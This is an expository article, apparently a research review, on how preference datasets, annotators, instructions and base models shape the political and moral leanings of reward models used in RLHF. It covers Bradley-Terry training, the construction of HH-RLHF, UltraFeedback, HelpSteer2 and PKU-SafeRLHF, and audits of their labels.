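# How the choice of preference dataset shapes the values of reward models

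## How a reward model can acquire values from comparisons

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and outputs a single number instead of text, with higher numbers for answers that people would prefer. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training technique that became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that score well.

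Developers train a reward model on human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. They then train the policy to raise the reward model's scores, rather than to satisfy people directly. If the scores are slightly higher for one side of a political question, training pushes the policy towards that side, even if nobody wanted this. The bias could come from the comparisons or from the language model the developers used to build the reward model. Telling these two sources apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

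### From labelled pairs to a score

A preference dataset contains at least a set of prompts, two answers to each prompt, and a label for each pair that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected (Shen, Sharma and Qin, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024). Public preference datasets such as HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer mostly hold tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. The labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model (an AI judge), or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

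Developers do not build the reward model from nothing. They take an existing language model, the base model, and attach a small linear layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. The link between that number and the labels is a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

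P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 0.85 gives 70%. Training adjusts the model so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.36 when the model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 0.85, and 1.21 when it ranks a pair wrongly by the same margin. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, and any values in a reward model have to show up as differences between the scores of different answers.

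Small differences in score can matter a good deal during policy training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from a reference model. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 0.1, a score advantage of 0.4 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(4), or about 55. Actual training stops short of the ideal solution but shifts the odds in the same direction.

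Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. The policy then defines an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's.

### What a single comparison changes

The simplest reward model to analyse is a linear one. Each answer has a list of features φ, each feature has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum w·φ. The assumption is an old one: *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces it to work by Springall in 1973. Write p for the probability that the model currently gives to the label in the dataset. One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes the weights by

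η × (1 − p) × (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

The first bracket controls how far the weights move. They move a long way if the model gave the label a low probability, and hardly at all if it already predicted the label. The second bracket controls the direction, which is always the difference between the two answers, so a feature that both answers share equally cancels out.

Suppose there are two features. Stance is 1 if an answer supports rent control and 0 if it opposes it. Detail is 1 for a thorough answer and 0 for a brief one. Training starts with a stance weight of 0.4 and a detail weight of zero.

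In the first dataset no pair differs in stance. Most prompts concern recipes or code, and where rents do come up, both answers take the same side. Annotators pick the more detailed answer 80% of the time. The detail weight climbs towards 1.39, the score difference that corresponds to 80%. The stance component of every update is zero, so the stance weight remains at 0.4. Now give the finished model two equally detailed answers on opposite sides of rent control. It predicts a preference of σ(0.4), or 60%, for the supporting one. No label expressed that preference, and another million pairs of the same kind would not remove it. (Weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, would shrink the 0.4, but the annotators' opinions would have nothing to do with it.)

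*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states that, in general, two sets of weights give identical choice probabilities exactly when their difference is orthogonal to every contrast in the data, meaning that the weights differ only in directions along which no two compared answers differ. In practice, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores can be used to compare items or features only if similar training comparisons connect them.

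Having very few comparisons that vary a feature can be nearly as bad as having none. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the error in the reward model's weights shrinks as data accumulate, but they measure the error only along directions in which the compared answers differ. They also construct a case in which one important feature varies in only one of n comparisons. The label on that comparison is wrong more than a quarter of the time, and when it is, a policy that picks the top-scoring answer chooses badly. The policy's expected shortfall therefore stays above a fixed amount however large n becomes.

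In the second dataset, the more detailed answer always supports rent control. The annotators still care only about detail and choose the detailed answer 80% of the time. Each update now raises both weights equally, because the two features differ by the same amount in every pair. The labels determine only the sum of the weights, which is 1.39. The stance weight rises from 0.4 to 0.89, and the detail weight rises from zero to 0.49. When two answers are equally detailed, the predicted preference for the one supporting rent control has risen from 60% to 71%, although none of the annotators held a view on rents.

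If the data included some pairs in which the detailed answer opposed rent control, a linear model with enough data and training would reduce the stance weight to zero, including the inherited 0.4. Training may end before then, however, as Lambert reports that developers most commonly pass over the preference data only once, to avoid overfitting. The model also needs a feature for whatever the annotators were actually responding to, because otherwise the proxy keeps its weight.

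### Why a neural network is less tidy

A real reward model has no separate feature for stance. Its features are the internal representations of the base model, which developers usually train along with the head. Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed to keep their main proofs tractable. In their extension to nonlinear rewards, gradients with respect to the model's parameters replace the features. A small training step on pair A then changes the score difference on pair B by roughly η(1 − p) times the inner product of the two pairs' gradients. That product was zero for a recipe pair and a rent-control pair in the linear example, but it need not be zero in a network that uses the same parameters for every topic. Labels on recipe pairs can therefore shift the scores for political answers, in a direction that depends on how the base model represents both.

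The starting weight of 0.4 has no exact counterpart either. The reward head is new and typically starts with random weights, so any inherited preference more plausibly comes from the representations beneath it. If the base model's representation of "a good answer" overlaps with its representation of one stance, a head that learns to reward good answers will also reward that stance to some degree.

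Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets of true and false statements, after removing the small amount of political content they had found (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, 2024). In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the trained models gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones. To check whether wording alone could explain this, the researchers trained a simple model that used only three-word sequences. It reproduced the lean on one dataset, which consisted of facts generated by language models, and showed no clear relation to it on the other three. Entangled features would produce such a result, but so would a lean already present in the base model. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because all twelve combinations used base models from one family, Pythia.

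### What counts as value content

A reward model's value content is the systematic difference in how it scores answers that vary in political stance, moral emphasis or treatment of harmful requests. A model can have value content without holding beliefs, and without anyone having intended the difference. Researchers measure value content with four kinds of test.

- Paired statements, for political preference: Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matched topics, and took the gap between the two average scores, divided by the pooled standard deviation.
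- Survey questions, also for political and social opinion: Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, scored each answer option, converted the scores into percentages with a softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total), and compared the percentages with the answers of demographic groups.
- Word lists, for moral preference: Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored single words as replies to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the ranks of words that psychologists had sorted into moral categories.
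- Safe and unsafe answer pairs, for safety preference: Shen and colleagues used RewardBench, a public test set, and counted how often the approved answer scored higher.

The results of these tests are not directly comparable. The safety test assumes a correct answer, so a reward model can fail it, whereas the political and moral tests measure a model's lean without defining a correct one. The survey results also depend on the scale of a model's scores. Doubling every score preserves the rankings but makes the percentages more extreme, so two reward models that rank answers identically can appear to match the public to different degrees. Elle therefore separates how closely a model matches respondents in absolute terms from the ranking of groups by how closely it matches them. That ranking is the relevant evidence of which groups a model favours.

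### Where the values could come from

Five ingredients go into a reward model, and any of them can introduce values. The most visible is the annotation instructions, which specify what annotators should reward. When an AI judge does the labelling, a written rubric may be the only thing people contribute.

Annotators and judges then decide whatever the instructions leave open. Their random mistakes are fairly harmless. When Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of pairs, reward models still reached 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out data, because the noise mainly pulled predicted preferences towards 50% and seldom reversed them. Consistent habits can do more harm. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison labels alone cannot separate what annotators value from what they notice and what they choose by default: for any proposed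 set of rewards, some set of default tendencies yields exactly the same labels. Collecting more labels of this kind or training a larger reward model does not solve the problem. What looks like a value in a reward model's scores may therefore reflect something that annotators overlooked.

The prompts and the response pool (the models or people whose answers were available for comparison) determine which differences between answers can be judged. The rejected answer may come from the same model as the chosen one, an earlier version of it, a deliberately adversarial generator, or a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse refusal or formatting preferences but not subtle truthfulness.

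A reward model gets its representations from its base model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models, on the same preference data with the same settings. The resulting reward models still ranked moral words differently, so the researchers conclude that "reward models are not a blank slate".

The training procedure may also affect a reward model's values. Christian and colleagues examined reward models that another team had trained with a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was still striking after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The regulariser may explain why the gap persisted, but those models were also trained on different data from the researchers' own, and the researchers call for more targeted experiments.

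To isolate one ingredient, an experiment has to vary it and hold the others still.

| Candidate source | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation instructions | The guidance, rubric or principles | Annotators or judge, prompts and answers, base model, training procedure |
| Annotators or AI judges | Who labels the pairs | Instructions, prompts and answers, base model, training procedure |
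| Prompts and response pool | The questions, or the origin of the answers | Instructions, annotators or judge, number of pairs, base model, training procedure |
| Base model | The language model at the start of training | The labelled pairs and the training procedure |
| Training procedure | Loss, regulariser, number of passes over the data | The labelled pairs and the base model |

Few studies manage this. Replacing one dataset with another changes what is in the first three rows of the table together, and published reward models can differ in all five. Fulay and colleagues found that the larger of three public reward models leaned further left, but they caution that the models' training data and methods also differed.

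The results of even a well-controlled experiment apply only to the conditions it held fixed. In the rent-control example, if no pair differs in stance, replacing the annotators doesn't change the stance weight, but using a base model with a different starting weight changes the result completely. If enough pairs differ only in stance, the annotators determine the final weight regardless of the starting weight.

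## How the main open preference datasets were made

Anyone can download HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 or PKU-SafeRLHF and train a reward model on it. The four datasets differ in who wrote the prompts, which models answered them, who compared the answers and what instructions the judges followed.

Anthropic built HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole collection, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail on the harmlessness half. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of people as the judge for *UltraFeedback*. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) built *PKU-SafeRLHF* at Peking University for safety research. NVIDIA built HelpSteer2. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) summarise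 its design in *Skywork-Reward* and include it in their own mixture of datasets.

| | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2022 | October 2023 | 2024 | June 2024 |
| Prompts | Crowdworkers, in live conversation | Six public datasets | Mostly ShareGPT | Mostly language models |
| Answers | Anthropic models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters | 17 models, four per prompt | Six language models and human writers | Three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
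| Judges | US crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Human annotators | 28 annotators working jointly with AI |
| Judged on | Helpfulness and honesty, or harmfulness | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Helpfulness and harmlessness, separately and combined |
| Size | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons | 340,025 pairs | About 10,000 pairs | About 166,800 labelled pairs |

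### Who asked and which models answered

The prompts in HH-RLHF come from conversations, not a fixed list. A crowdworker chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from whichever reply the worker picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based job and picked the better reply. In the red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse one. For the red-teaming comparisons, the researchers trained their reward models, which they call preference models, to score the reply the worker didn't pick higher.

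Helpfulness conversations drift toward better replies, while red-teaming conversations drift toward more harmful ones. After a few turns of red-teaming, the conversation already contains the more harmful replies the worker chose, and both of the new replies may be bad as well. Bai and colleagues wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they concede that such data are probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and they advise others to have workers pick the better reply. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn which of two harmful answers is worse but have few examples of good answers to harmful requests.

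The response pool also changed during the project. At first, workers talked to a single model, which the researchers had trained to behave as if it had just read a set of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues. This phase yielded 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones. In the next phase, a model typically wrote 16 replies, and a preference model trained on the earlier comparisons chose which ones workers saw. This added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming ones. The last 22,000, all on helpfulness, came mainly from models trained with RLHF. So about 95% of the red-teaming comparisons involve the original model, while most of the helpfulness comparisons involve responses shaped by workers' earlier preferences.

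Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from existing collections, including 20,000 from ShareGPT, a set of users' conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool that ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. They included strong and weak models from the same family so that a family's writing style would not always coincide with good answers. This guards against the problem in the rent-control example, where detail and stance always went together, but only for features that vary within a family. If all the strong models in the pool shared a political lean, that lean would still be correlated with answer quality.

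They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as stating its confidence as a percentage. Each principle targeted truthfulness, honesty or helpfulness, so the answers vary in those qualities by design. Any variation in political stance is unintended and comes from the prompts and models.

Language models wrote most of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, as well as the responses. A 70-billion-parameter Alpaca model produced 63.6% of the prompts, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, a model meant not to refuse requests, produced 14.0%. Ji and colleagues prepared guidelines and examples for each category of harm and asked for prompts at three levels of severity. Smaller Alpaca models then answered the prompts. The researchers had made the newer ones by fine-tuning pretrained Llama models on a public set of 52,000 instructions. They avoided ready-made chat models partly because they wanted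 the training history to be transparent. This probably also made harmful answers easier to obtain, since their models had not gone through the safety training that commercial chat models receive.

The share of data concerned with harm varies widely across the four datasets. About 27% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF come from red-teaming, and nearly all of PKU-SafeRLHF concerns harm. Cui and colleagues state that they did not intentionally add safety-oriented conversations to UltraFeedback.

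### What the judges had to reward

Bai and colleagues did not want to define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. The basic instruction in the helpfulness task was to choose the more helpful and honest reply, but workers could follow a link to a longer page with quite specific norms. A good assistant was supposed to help as a friend or an expert would, be humble, and encourage the user to seek expert advice on important or sensitive questions. It was also supposed to avoid condoning obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and to politely refuse requests for help with something "highly inappropriate". Workers were supposed to distrust web links and statistics, and never to reward a model for claiming to have a family or to have looked something up.

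Because of that last rule, the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF doesn't measure only helpfulness, since a worker who followed the rule would sometimes prefer a refusal. Anthropic later suggested that its regular workers try requests that only look bad, such as turning an angry email full of swearing into a friendly one, to separate helpfulness from harmlessness more precisely in the data.

Red-teamers had even more freedom. Their task was to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and they had a short list of example topics. Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective. The message to regular workers suggested treating factual errors about vital information as harmful too. Red-teamers may therefore have rejected a reply because it was insulting, dangerous or factually wrong, and the dataset does not record which.

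Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest preference. The longer instructions told workers to use the middle of the scale when two replies were equally good or both had serious problems, so the filter removed most of these comparisons. If workers found it harder to choose between political answers than between others, the filter would have removed a disproportionate share of them, but Bai and colleagues do not report what it removed.

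UltraFeedback's instructions are more specific. GPT-4 saw all four answers to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It followed a written standard and briefly justified each score. For instruction-following, an irrelevant answer gets 1, one that meets the goal but neglects a restriction gets 3, and one that meets every requirement gets 5. This score doesn't depend on whether the request should have been answered, so a refusal gets the lowest score if the standard is read literally.

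An AI judge given a written rubric can still apply its own idea of a good answer. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks when to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4 gave two of the four answers a 5 for instruction-following and, in justifying both scores, mentioned their advice to consult a healthcare professional, which the user had not requested and the rubric does not cover. The advice can't explain the scores, since all four answers contained something similar, but the justifications do show GPT-4 giving credit for caution when rating instruction-following.

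Cui and colleagues turned the ratings into preferences by averaging each answer's four scores. In a separate run, GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10, and the researchers trained another reward model on those overall scores. Two reward models trained on UltraFeedback can therefore learn from different labels.

HelpSteer2's annotators rated every answer on five attributes, but Liu and colleagues followed the dataset's creators and formed pairs from the helpfulness rating alone. This left 7,221 pairs in which the chosen answer was rated more helpful. NVIDIA changed the protocol in later releases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) adds preferences to the ratings, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains human-annotated preferences across a range of tasks and languages. If a study names only "HelpSteer" as its training data, readers can't tell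 which kind of label it used.

PKU-SafeRLHF labels harm in the most detail. Annotators, working with an AI system, first checked each answer against 19 categories of harm and graded how severe any harm was. Minor harm is harm an individual can recover from without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires the authorities or professionals to step in, and severe harm tends to affect whole groups and have lasting effects. Annotators then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so the same answer can win one comparison and lose the other. For a further set of labels, they weighed both and chose one answer.

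Ji and colleagues collected the separate and the combined labels in parallel on the same pairs. This makes PKU-SafeRLHF unusually useful for studying whether instructions shape values, because the prompts and answers stay the same while the instructions change.

### One request under each set of instructions

Suppose a user asks how to do a five-day water-only fast at home, which is legal but can be dangerous. Answer A is a complete daily plan without warnings. Answer B is a shorter plan that lists danger signs and advises seeing a doctor first. Answer C politely declines and recommends a doctor. Nobody labelled these answers, so the verdicts are guesses based on the instructions.

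A crowdworker on Anthropic's helpfulness task would probably choose B, because the longer instructions favour humility and expert advice on sensitive questions. C would probably come last, because fasting is not "highly inappropriate". A red-teamer picks the most harmful reply, most likely A, so B and C would both rank above it once the researchers reverse the label. Between B and C, the red-teamer might well call B more harmful, since C gives the user nothing to act on. HH-RLHF could then contain one label that ranks B above C and another that ranks them the other way round, and a reward model would have to infer from the rest of the conversation which one applies.

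Under UltraFeedback's scoring, the refusal (C) loses fairly easily. If GPT-4 gives C the full 5 marks for truthfulness and honesty but 1 for instruction-following and helpfulness, C averages 3. A would average 4 even if its overconfidence reduced its truthfulness and honesty scores to 3, as long as it got full marks on the other two. HelpSteer2's helpfulness rating would also put C last, and the order of A and B would depend on whether the annotator finds warnings helpful.

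In PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness label would favour A or B over C, and the harmlessness label would favour C over A. The combined label depends on how the annotator weighs helpfulness against harmlessness. Reward models trained on only one of the first two labels would therefore score refusals differently depending on which label was used, even though the same people had judged the same answers.

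### Where political and moral questions come in

None of these protocols measures political stance directly. The longer instructions that Bai and colleagues reproduce give no guidance on political balance, and a worker who disliked an answer about taxes had only the words "helpful" and "honest" to guide the rating. The four aspects that GPT-4 scored for UltraFeedback and the five attributes in HelpSteer2 don't mention politics or morality.

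Moral questions come up far more often in the red-teaming data. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common tag was discrimination and injustice, followed by hate speech and offensive language, then violence and incitement. So in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, workers made many comparisons between answers about race, gender and other groups, using their own sense of what counts as harmful. If HH-RLHF has political effects, they more plausibly come from these comparisons than from explicit questions about parties or policies.

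PKU-SafeRLHF has a more explicit list of harms, which starts with endangering national security and includes discriminatory behaviour, disrupting public order, environmental damage and animal abuse. What counts as harm under some of these categories depends heavily on where the annotator lives. For example, advice on organising a protest without a permit might seem like a threat to public order to one person and ordinary civic information to another. Ji and colleagues do not analyse their labels for such differences, so the labels may have political content, but this would need to be tested.

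### Who the judges were and how far they agreed

Bai and colleagues recruited US-based workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork. They also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers, whose data looked considerably worse in spot checks, though the researchers did not study this systematically. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers kept workers who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, because they expected good writers to also be good judges. They did not select for agreement with other people's labels. A small group of fluent US-based writers therefore had a large influence on one of the most widely used preference datasets.

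The red-teaming workforce was bigger, with 324 people, though about 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 82% were white and 64% had at least a college degree. Among 28 of the regular workers, 68% were white and 71% had a degree. The published results cover gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability, but not politics or religion. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether, for example, older workers labelled differently from younger ones.

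Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators with experience of labelling text for commercial language models, and paid them about $8 to $9 an hour. They compare this pay with Beijing's minimum wage, which suggests that the annotators worked in Beijing, but they give no breakdown of the annotators' backgrounds.

Each HH-RLHF label is one crowdworker's choice. When Anthropic researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the students' majority 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with one another on 55% to 58% of pairs. Ties were allowed, so chance agreement was about 33%. On a scale where chance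 is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the researchers' agreement with the crowdworkers is about 0.26 and GPT-4's agreement with an individual student is about 0.40.

That makes GPT-4 look like a more dependable judge than the crowdworkers, but the tests used different answers, judges and standards of comparison. Ganguli and colleagues instead had reviewers rate the success of red-team attacks on a five-point scale, and the reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.32. Ji and colleagues say that joint human and AI annotation made the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF more consistent than those in BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same group, but their main text gives no agreement rate. They acknowledge that annotators varied in how they applied the harm categories.

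Low agreement may come from random slips or from real differences in values. If it comes from differences in values, the few workers who labeled the most comparisons have the most influence on the dataset. HH-RLHF has only one label per comparison, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish slips from differences in values.

### Mixtures and shared parts

Developers of strong reward models rarely train on a single dataset. Liu and colleagues report that Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 on about 1.5 million public comparisons and 1.4 million of its own. They also describe a mixture of eight sources with roughly 700,000 pairs, more than half of them labeled by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

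UltraRM, the reward model that Cui and colleagues released with UltraFeedback, was trained mostly on other datasets despite its name. Of its 749,702 training pairs, 45% come from UltraFeedback, 26% from the Reddit posts in Stanford SHP, and 12% from an OpenAI dataset of summaries. The remaining 16%, or 118,263 pairs, are the entire helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. If UltraRM shares a value with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, those pairs could be the reason. The researchers also trained a version on UltraFeedback alone, which is better for isolating that dataset's effect.

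The sources in the mixture also differ in how strongly they influence the reward model. UltraRM's loss subtracts a margin of up to 1 from the score difference when the judge's ratings were far apart, but uses no margin for data that contain only a ranking, such as HH-RLHF. At the start of training, when two answers have equal scores, the factor (1 − p) from the update rule is 0.5 for an HH-RLHF pair and 0.73 for an UltraFeedback pair with the full margin. GPT-4's strongest preferences therefore initially move the weights about one and a half times as far as a crowdworker's choice, if the answers differ by the same amount.

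The Skywork-Reward collection is smaller, with 81,973 pairs in the composition that Liu and colleagues report, but its sources are just as mixed. About 73% of the pairs come from Magpie, a family of datasets in which Llama models wrote both the questions and the answers. The model wrote five answers to each question, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. A reward model trained on these pairs therefore learns to imitate ArmoRM, including any values ArmoRM had. The researchers also selected heavily for programming and for mathematics, which makes up half of the Magpie pairs. Requests for advice, where values seem more likely to matter, make up under 8%.

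HelpSteer2 makes up 9% of the Skywork collection. Another 10% comes from OffsetBias, in which GPT-4 was the judge and the rejected answers look polished but contain specific errors. The last 8% comes from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests with answers that either comply or refuse. Liu and colleagues preferred the refusal if the request was labelled harmful and the compliant answer if it was labelled benign. Under this rule, the fasting request would give opposite preferences depending on its label, and the cautious answer B would count as compliance. The researchers kept only adversarial requests, which disguise their intent, because an early version of their reward model already handled the plain ones well.

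Datasets can also overlap without sharing any labelled pairs. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 both draw prompts from ShareGPT, so they probably cover similar topics even though GPT-4 judged one and people judged the other. GPT-4 also judged OffsetBias, which is part of the Skywork collection, so a finding that appears in both UltraFeedback and Skywork might reflect GPT-4's preferences twice. Two datasets would need different prompts, answer models and judges to count as independent evidence, and a researcher has to check each of these separately.

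## What audits find in the labelled comparisons

The instructions for the main preference datasets barely mention politics or morality, but the labels could still favour some values over others. Researchers can check for this without training a reward model by examining the chosen and rejected answers. They need to compare the values in the two answers rather than just count the values in the text, because only differences between the answers affect training.

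### How often values appear

The simplest audit counts the values that appear in the comparisons. For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) first built a list of values by searching nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value". They narrowed 2,361 results to 120 articles, assigned each article one dominant value and grouped these values into seven categories: information seeking (facts for immediate use), wisdom and knowledge (deeper understanding), duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice together with human and animal rights.

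Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. On 200 texts that all five labelled, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used the labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, and ran it on all 338,704 texts in HH-RLHF, half of them chosen and half rejected. They also ran it on OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which contain answers from a model that could browse the web, and on the Alpaca GPT-4 data, which contains instructions with answers by GPT-4. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84% correct. The classifier was best at recognising justice and rights and worst at empathy and well-being.

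| Category | HH-RLHF chosen | HH-RLHF rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues are mainly concerned about how rare justice and other social values are. For a reward model, the difference between the first two columns matters more, and it is very small. If the linear model from the rent-control example has one feature per category and all its weights start at zero, the average update to each weight is proportional to the category's share of the chosen texts minus its share of the rejected ones. For wisdom and knowledge, that difference is 0.13 percentage points, or about 220 texts out of 169,352. For justice, it is zero to two decimal places. So a value can make up a third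 of a dataset while a reward model learns almost nothing from the labels about whether to prefer it.

The WebGPT and Alpaca columns can't show a preference at all, because the researchers classified only one answer to each question.

Even the match between the HH-RLHF columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier read the user's messages as well as the assistant's replies. In one text that the researchers coded as justice, the user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" Almost any other reply would probably have received the same code. The chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF are also identical up to the final reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so in a long conversation it may never have reached that reply.

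The categories also record which value a text involves, but not whether the answer respects it. In one chosen text coded as civility, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant cooperates. A polite refusal could have received the same code, although the two answers would teach a reward model opposite things.

### How far the two answers differ in stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the value gap, their term for the difference between the values expressed in the chosen and rejected answers of each pair. They had noticed that training language models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF hardly changed the models' stances on contested topics, and they suspected that the two answers expressed nearly the same values.

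The researchers started with 550 questions from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values with people from 75 countries. There were 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration, the death penalty and climate action. The researchers converted these questions and the items in each preference dataset into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. They kept the items whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to that of one of the questions (vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1) and assigned each item that question's topic.

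GPT-4o then read each conversation and judged whether it supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers used the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the three options, rescaled to sum to 1, so each answer had three numbers: s for support, n for neutral and o for oppose. The value gap is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers:

gap = √[(s₁ − s₂)² + (n₁ − n₂)² + (o₁ − o₂)²]

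where 1 marks the chosen answer and 2 the rejected one. Suppose GPT-4o rates the chosen answer 0.2 for support, 0.7 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose, and the rejected answer 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The gap is 0.14. The largest possible gap is 1.41, which occurs when GPT-4o is certain about both answers and puts them in different categories.

In most pairs from both datasets, Bhatia and colleagues found very little difference between the two answers' stances on a value. They show the results as histograms and give no average. According to the researchers, most pairs differ in length, tone or writing style. They also built a dataset by having another language model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a value and once opposing it. Using the same measure, they found many large differences in that dataset, so the measure can detect a difference in stance when one exists.

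The stance classifier seems fairly reliable on the material the researchers tested. Two of them checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched GPT-4o's in 93% of 25,000 cases. But these were answers from the models they were training, not from the preference datasets. For the datasets, they asked GPT-4o for the stance of the whole conversation. If that included the user's messages, which are the same for both answers, the two answers would have looked more alike, much as in *Value Imprint*.

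The neutral category also obscures the difference between refusals and balanced discussions. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral items from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A pair with one of each would have a gap close to zero, even if annotators strongly preferred one of them.

The gap also has no direction. In a hypothetical dataset, one answer in every pair might be more supportive of immigration by 0.05 in GPT-4o's probability, with no other difference between the two. The gap would be about 0.07 in every pair, which would look negligible in a histogram. But if annotators chose the more supportive answer 60% of the time, a linear model that fully fitted the labels would need a weight of about 8 on support, and it would be almost certain to prefer a clearly supportive answer to one that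 showed no support. Actual training moves slowly along such small differences and would probably stop long before the weight grew that large. Real pairs also differ in many other ways that could account for the labels. Still, the average signed difference would be a better guide to what a reward model learns, because it reflects how small gaps in the same direction add up and large gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

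### What the response pool lets annotators choose between

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for two kinds of preference in a dataset without deciding in advance which values to search for. Measurable preferences are the ways the answers differ, and expressed preferences are the differences that predict the labels.

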